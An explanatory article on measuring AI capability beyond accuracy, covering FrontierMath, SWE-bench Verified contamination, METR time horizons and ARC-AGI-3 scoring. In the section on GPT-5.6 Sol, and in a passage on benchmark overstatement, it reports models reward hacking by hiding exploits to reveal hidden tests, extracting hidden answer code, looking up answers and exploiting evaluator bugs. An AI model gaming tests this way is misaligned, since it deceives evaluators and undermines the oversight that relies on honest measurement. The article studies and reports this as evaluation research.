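# Measuring open-ended and self-improving AI capabilities beyond accuracy

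## What an accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Most evaluations report accuracy, the share of test items that a system gets right. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and people increasingly base decisions about funding, regulation and safety work on them. Researchers have also proposed measuring how long a task a system can finish, how quickly it learns, whether it can improve itself, and how much progress it makes for the money spent. Each of these measures drops an assumption that accuracy scores depend on.

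### From single answers to a percentage

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, define a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies some criterion, such as correctness. Accuracy is about the simplest there is. Give each item a mark xᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Over n items the score is

accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

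FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, scores only the final answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0, however good the reasoning.

Agent tasks look quite different, but their results are averaged in the same way. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps towards a goal, such as reading code, editing files and running programs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that the AI company OpenAI released in August 2024, takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the pass rule. The agent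 sees the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. Its change passes only if every test succeeds, both the tests that failed because of the bug and the older ones that check that everything else still works. The whole session contributes a single xᵢ to the average.

An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and the choice of harness can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a harness that let it carry its own notes forward, and 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score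 with seven subscripts: the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Changing any of the five between the model and the date can change the score even when the model stays the same.

Chance also affects the score. If the items are treated as a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 60 out of 100 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier through its web app and six on Epoch's own harness, 13% both times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs solved eight different problems in total, so only four were solved in both.

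### The assumptions behind the average

An accuracy score covers only tasks written before the test begins and gives no credit for anything else a system does. Measures of open-endedness don't require tasks to be set in advance. They depend on whether the system's continuing output is new to an observer and whether the observer can learn from it.

An accuracy score also requires known answers. People who write FrontierMath's hardest problems spend some weeks on research in their own field and then compress the result into a question that a program can mark, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Evaluations on open research questions and real projects have no answer key, so they rely on experts or, in mathematics, a proof checker to judge the work.

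An average counts every item equally, so a two-minute task and a two-day task each count for 1/n of the score. The time horizon instead orders tasks by how long they take skilled people. An average can also hide weakness in one field behind strength in another, as can more elaborate composites. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one figure. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

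An accuracy score doesn't reflect how much computation or money a model used. Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) on a single FrontierMath problem, and a correct answer earns one point whether it took 100,000 tokens or nearly a million. Comparisons of progress per dollar and per GPU-hour account for these resources, for example by finding the budget at which an agent and human experts make equal progress.

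Accuracy scores also cannot exceed 100%, so two systems that solve every problem get the same score, however much their abilities differ. Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research have no such limit, since a threefold speed-up can become a tenfold one.

The remaining assumption is that the system does not change. Suppose that two systems each attempt a 100-question test ten times and both score 60% on the last attempt. System A scored 60% on all ten attempts, while System B started at 20% and rose evenly to 60%. An average over all ten attempts separates them, at 60% for A and 40% for B, but a system stuck at 40% throughout would have the same average as B. Only the full series of scores shows that B gained 40 points from experience. Learning efficiency measures that gain per unit of experience, and tests of self-improving systems check whether lasting changes that a system makes to its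 own code, harness or weights raise its later results.

If B saw the same 100 items each time, its score may have risen only because it memorised them. A held-out test guards against this by using items that the system and its developers have not used for improvement. FrontierMath has a held-out set because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems then in use in the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-out ones. Training on the visible problems would have raised the first score relative to the second, and with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant.

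### Saturation: FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch created FrontierMath because older mathematics tests were saturated. When it was introduced in November 2024, with 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, the leading models solved under 2%. Better models soon made those tiers too easy, and in July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. According to 量子位, Epoch's website once suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

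AI models took fourteen months to saturate Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. The corrected version, released on 12 June, repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. On that set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

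The 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of problems. Nineteen of the original 50 needed repair or removal, and if each of those defects had turned a right answer into a zero, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the first version. The repairs can explain only part of the rise, because models also improved within each set, from 5% to 38% on the old one and from 75% to 97.6% on the new one. Tier 4 can no longer distinguish Astra from a better successor. Epoch scores models on the 41 problems it has not published, so each problem is worth 2.4 points and 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers.

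### Defects and leaks: SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI examined the test for the reason. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these problems.

Most of the faulty problems had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Others had tests that were too broad. One task came from a change to a mathematics library that fixed three separate bugs, but the task described only one of them and the tests checked all three. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% defect rate does not apply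 to the whole benchmark. Still, the faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the 500. If none of those could be passed legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, not far above the record at the time.

Some models passed such problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called edit_only, which the problem statement did not explicitly require, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. This is contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a system's training data or in material it can look up. To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix from a snippet of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted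 a comment in the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the fix when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples like these rather than a rate, so it is unclear how many points the leaks added to the models' scores.

The two faults make each other worse. A test that requires a function name missing from the task description penalises a model that works from the description and favours one that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

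### Scores that run too high and too low

These cases raise the question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the capability it is said to measure. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. A shortcut that produced the right answer would have earned the same point.

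Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate capability. They can overstate it because any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models on tasks much like benchmark items, and some evaluation platforms double as training platforms. A held-out test gives only partial protection if the training tasks closely resemble it. Reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the task does not permit or intend, can also make a model look more capable than it is. Agents have looked up answers online and exploited bugs in the evaluation software. Even a legitimate pass can overstate capability, since project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass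 the tests.

Benchmarks can understate capability when an agent fails for incidental reasons. If a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a badly built button stops the agent, the evaluator records a zero for the skill under test. Small budgets can also lead benchmarks to understate capability. An experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to repeat across hundreds of tasks, so benchmarks run on much less. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know the most an agent can do under favourable conditions, because that gives early warning of what may soon be common. An average over many cheap runs is a poor guide to that maximum.

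This last complaint is partly about something other than typical performance, which is what an average measures. Typical performance still matters to anyone who plans to rely on a system, and the paper acknowledges that a single success under favourable conditions may reveal little about the next attempt. It proposes supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which experts judge an agent on a few long real-world tasks by studying what it did. The other complaints are harder to dismiss, because a score of, say, 70% doesn't show which errors affected it or whether they cancel out.

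### Should a score rest on a theory of capability?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, locate the trouble further back. In their view a score is a measurement only if the evaluator has first said what being capable means, and most evaluators have not. Reporting an average silently adopts classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for human examinees:

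observed score φ = true score θ + random error ε

Using average accuracy to measure ability assumes that measurement errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. It also treats every item as equally informative.

Item response theory, the basis of many adaptive school tests, makes different assumptions. It gives the probability of a right answer on item i as σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where θ is the test-taker's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is a function that maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Two language models with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates, depending on which items they missed. Jo and Wilson applied this theory to seven open-source language models and eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because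 that task's questions were easier. The assumptions mattered more in theories that split ability into separate skills. When Jo and Wilson added a skill called world knowledge, the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly on the same answers, because missing knowledge now accounted for some of the failures.

Jo and Wilson also doubt that the errors of AI systems are random. A language model's answer can change with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the preceding conversation. A benchmark typically phrases each question only one way, and the same small team writes all the questions, so these shifts may not average out. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state on an "Evaluation Card" what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the test holds fixed, and whether the result holds under another plausible theory.

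Jo and Wilson accept the use of accuracy for quick comparison without an underlying theory, but they argue that the score still depends on assumptions, which start to matter once people cite it outside its original setting. In their own experiment, accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the plain average may often be enough for picking the better of two models. The case for a theory is stronger when someone wants to say how much better one model is, or what it is better at.

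### The case for accuracy

Accuracy is easy to measure because a program can do the marking. Other people can repeat the test and compare everyone's results on one scale. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits shared targets of this kind with much of machine learning's success over fifty years. They acknowledge that their own evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They also think a saturated benchmark is still useful, since it can measure how reliably and efficiently systems reach the top score.

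Fixed tests also guard against selective reporting. AI systems have recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. They gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved conjectures, with $300 to spend on each, and used a proof checker to verify the results. GPT-6 Astra, which had recently saturated Tier 4, resolved two. This test needs no answer key, but its result of 3% is still an accuracy score.

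Costa reviewed 56 sources on ways to measure AI progress and found no single number that could replace the others, so he recommends a portfolio of measures. Many of the measures that would go into it are still based on accuracy. A learning curve is a series of accuracy scores, and a time horizon comes from fitting a curve to passes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Broken tests and leaked solutions therefore distort those measures too.

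## How long a task an AI agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It has no upper limit, so it can show growth over many years, and forecasters rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project's forecasters called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*.

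### How METR produces the number

The tasks come from three collections. HCAST is a varied set of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems that should take an expert about eight hours each. The third contains 66 short software tasks. A program can mark every task, and each must be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

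METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

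Next METR puts the model in a harness, adjusts the setup on a small development set, and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that earlier models got about eight runs per task. METR uses automated checks and human reviewers to detect reward hacking, and also checks that the model had enough tokens to finish. Each run counts as a pass or a fail.

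The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from 1 towards 0, to the agent's passes and failures against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is 1 and P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b).

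Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. Those two points determine the slope:

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For a 16-hour task, or 960 minutes, the curve then gives P = 1 / (1 + (960/289)^0.58), or about 33%. This is an illustration, and METR's own fit may differ, partly because METR weights some tasks more than others. The curve is shallow, so an agent with a horizon of almost five hours has a one-in-three chance of completing a task of two working days but still fails one time in five at a task of under half an hour. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is implausible. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could change the result.

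An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore accounts for only part of what makes it hard for an agent. The horizon is also different from the time an agent can work alone, because it is measured in the time people take, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

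### Results and revisions

METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The new estimates mostly lay within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide.

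On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. This lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The first four values below date from January, before the correction.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
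| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Growth has sped up, but the change of tasks may account for part of the difference. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both suites and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. At that slope, two systems whose horizons differ by a factor of 4 on the old suite would differ by a factor of about 5.3 on the new one, and a doubling time of 100 days would shrink to 83 with no change in the models. With only seven systems, the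 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect could be close to zero. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit came from this METR programme. These results share tasks and methods, so they can't count as independent confirmations of a trend.

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.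 That is longer than the 89 days from January but much shorter than seven months. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Few long tasks, and uncertain times for them

A horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. By early 2026, the leading models' horizons were close to the upper end of METR's suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the figures for how long humans take on the long ones are more often guesses. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements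 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Errors in the human times make the fitted curve too flat. For a model whose horizon is close to the longest tasks in the suite, this raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Horizons also depend on which tasks are included. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which METR attributes to high scores on RE-Bench that seem legitimate rather than to contamination.

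Another correction, in the opposite direction, accounts for failed human attempts. METR bases a task's length only on the people who completed it, even if half of those who tried failed. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that changes all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the measured lengths of long tasks more than those of short ones, but this remains untested.

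The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but nearly matched METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the uneven scale may account for some of the growth measured in those two years.

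These results are much better evidence that horizons have grown quickly than that any particular estimate is accurate. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 roughly means that its horizon is longer than Opus 4.5's and probably between one working day and two weeks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated (reward hacked) more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

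The same runs gave three very different horizons, depending on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

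None of the treatments is neutral. Counting the attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as doing the work, and the result is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work, reflects this missing data.

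METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It notes that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3 hours might change with different instructions. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it, rather than on Sol's measured time horizon.

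### Steady doubling or a levelling curve

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so in its trend the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that levels off fits the data at least as well. They fitted a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out, to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, before several of the models in the data had come out. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

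Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these errors is not fair. They fit their sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons dominate the fit. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues also tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They present the sigmoid, which levels off, as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

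METR replies that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential early on, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In its original paper, an exponential also fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

Later measurements are evidence against the simple sigmoid. This curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about 274 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite before the paper appeared, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the revised suite.

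Ge and colleagues propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. The product can look exponential for years because one sigmoid takes off as the other flattens, and it levels off only after both have. This model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's trend until about July. The November results, as Faisal reports them, show no levelling off, although METR had changed its tasks again. Even so, Ge and colleagues are right to warn that if the trend depends on a series of breakthroughs, its past smoothness doesn't guarantee the next one.

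### Partial success and unequal budgets

METR acknowledges two further weaknesses in its method. Pass-or-fail scoring gives an agent that just misses the pass mark the same 0 as one that achieves nothing. The method also doesn't fully specify how many tokens or how much computing power and calendar time the agent and the person may use. METR says this matters little if agents stop making progress long before they cost as much as a person. It matters more when an agent is still making progress at that cost, since a larger budget could then turn some of its failures into passes. METR partly guards against this by checking that a model had enough tokens. It has since proposed an expenditure horizon for problems where it can score partial progress. This is the budget at which an agent and human experts make equal progress.

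### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Most jobs don't consist of self-contained tasks that a program can mark. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would be faster. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

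AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, when the leading models were reportedly completing week-long tasks on METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The companies' tasks and time estimates differ from METR's, so these ratios are rough, and METR never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. But the gap is too wide to treat a week-long horizon as a week of a researcher's job. The company figures are rising too, with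 OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks up from 23% in March to 46% in October.

A time horizon is, in effect, accuracy reweighted by human time. The reweighting makes the result easier to interpret and lets it keep growing as long as evaluators can supply longer tasks. But the time horizon provides no direct evidence about learning or self-improvement. METR's six runs on a task are independent, so an agent can't use what it learned on the first attempt to do better on the second. And when a new model has a longer horizon, that shows only that its developers built a more capable system, not whether earlier models helped them build it.

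## How efficiently a system learns from experience

Learning efficiency can show whether an agent gets better with practice, which a time horizon can't. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining and measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets, rather than by how skilled it already is. Two chess players with the same rating and the same starting knowledge would differ on this measure if one had reached that rating after 50 games and the other after 5,000.

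### How training data can buy skill

An AI system that has practised on millions of games may beat every human at one game and still be slow to learn the next. Chollet therefore published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, on which practice was supposed to help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembered answers don't help.

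A developer can still get a high score on such puzzles by training a model on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third version of the benchmark, describes how. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After many rounds, most test puzzles closely resemble ones the model has already solved, so it has little left to learn during the test. Unlike ordinary contamination, this can happen even if the test puzzles never leaked.

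The Foundation believes this happened to the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. The benchmark uses those colour codes, but the prompt didn't give them or mention the benchmark. This is good evidence that such puzzles were in the training data, though it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

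### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

The third version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It has to find out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

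The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge helps. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they assume only basic notions such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for one program that could solve both. If it was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. Random play shouldn't beat a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers tolerate some lucky wins on the opening level. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

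Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can finish them all.

The number of actions these people took sets the yardstick. For each level, the designers rank everyone who completed it by action count and take the upper-median player, for example the third best of five. If that player needed h actions and the agent needed a, the paper gives the agent's score on the level as

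S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human count is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)², or 25%, and one that takes 200 actions scores 1%. An agent that doesn't finish scores 0. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

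The printed formula seems to have the square in the wrong place. It would give an agent that needed 10 actions a score of 1.15², or about 132%, but the same paper says the maximum for a level is 115%. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's rule as min(1.15, (h/a)²), which caps the score at 115%. The two versions agree whenever the agent takes more actions than the human.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If an agent completes three levels of a five-level game with scores of 100%, 25% and 25%, its score for the game is

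(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 0.15

or 15%. Even perfect play on those three levels would have earned no more than 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

This score counts only moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning between moves isn't counted, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one. Practice before the test isn't counted either. To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. This loses little credit on the level itself, since finishing it at that point would earn only 4%, and ARC Prize considers the loss negligible. But the agent also can't reach the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

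### From half a percent to two different records

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score on its semi-private set of 55 games was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI reported the 99.9% in its launch announcement and said Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

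The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. At launch, ARC Prize did not allow custom harnesses for official scores. In official runs, the model got a short instruction to win the game, and its visible reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses like these mostly measure how much their designers know about particular games.

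OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official setup for a different reason. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning and left only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

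ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting, 45 at high and about 80 at low. The model's weights are the same throughout, so the score reflects both the model and the harness. On this test, how the harness handled memory mattered more than how much the model reasoned. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

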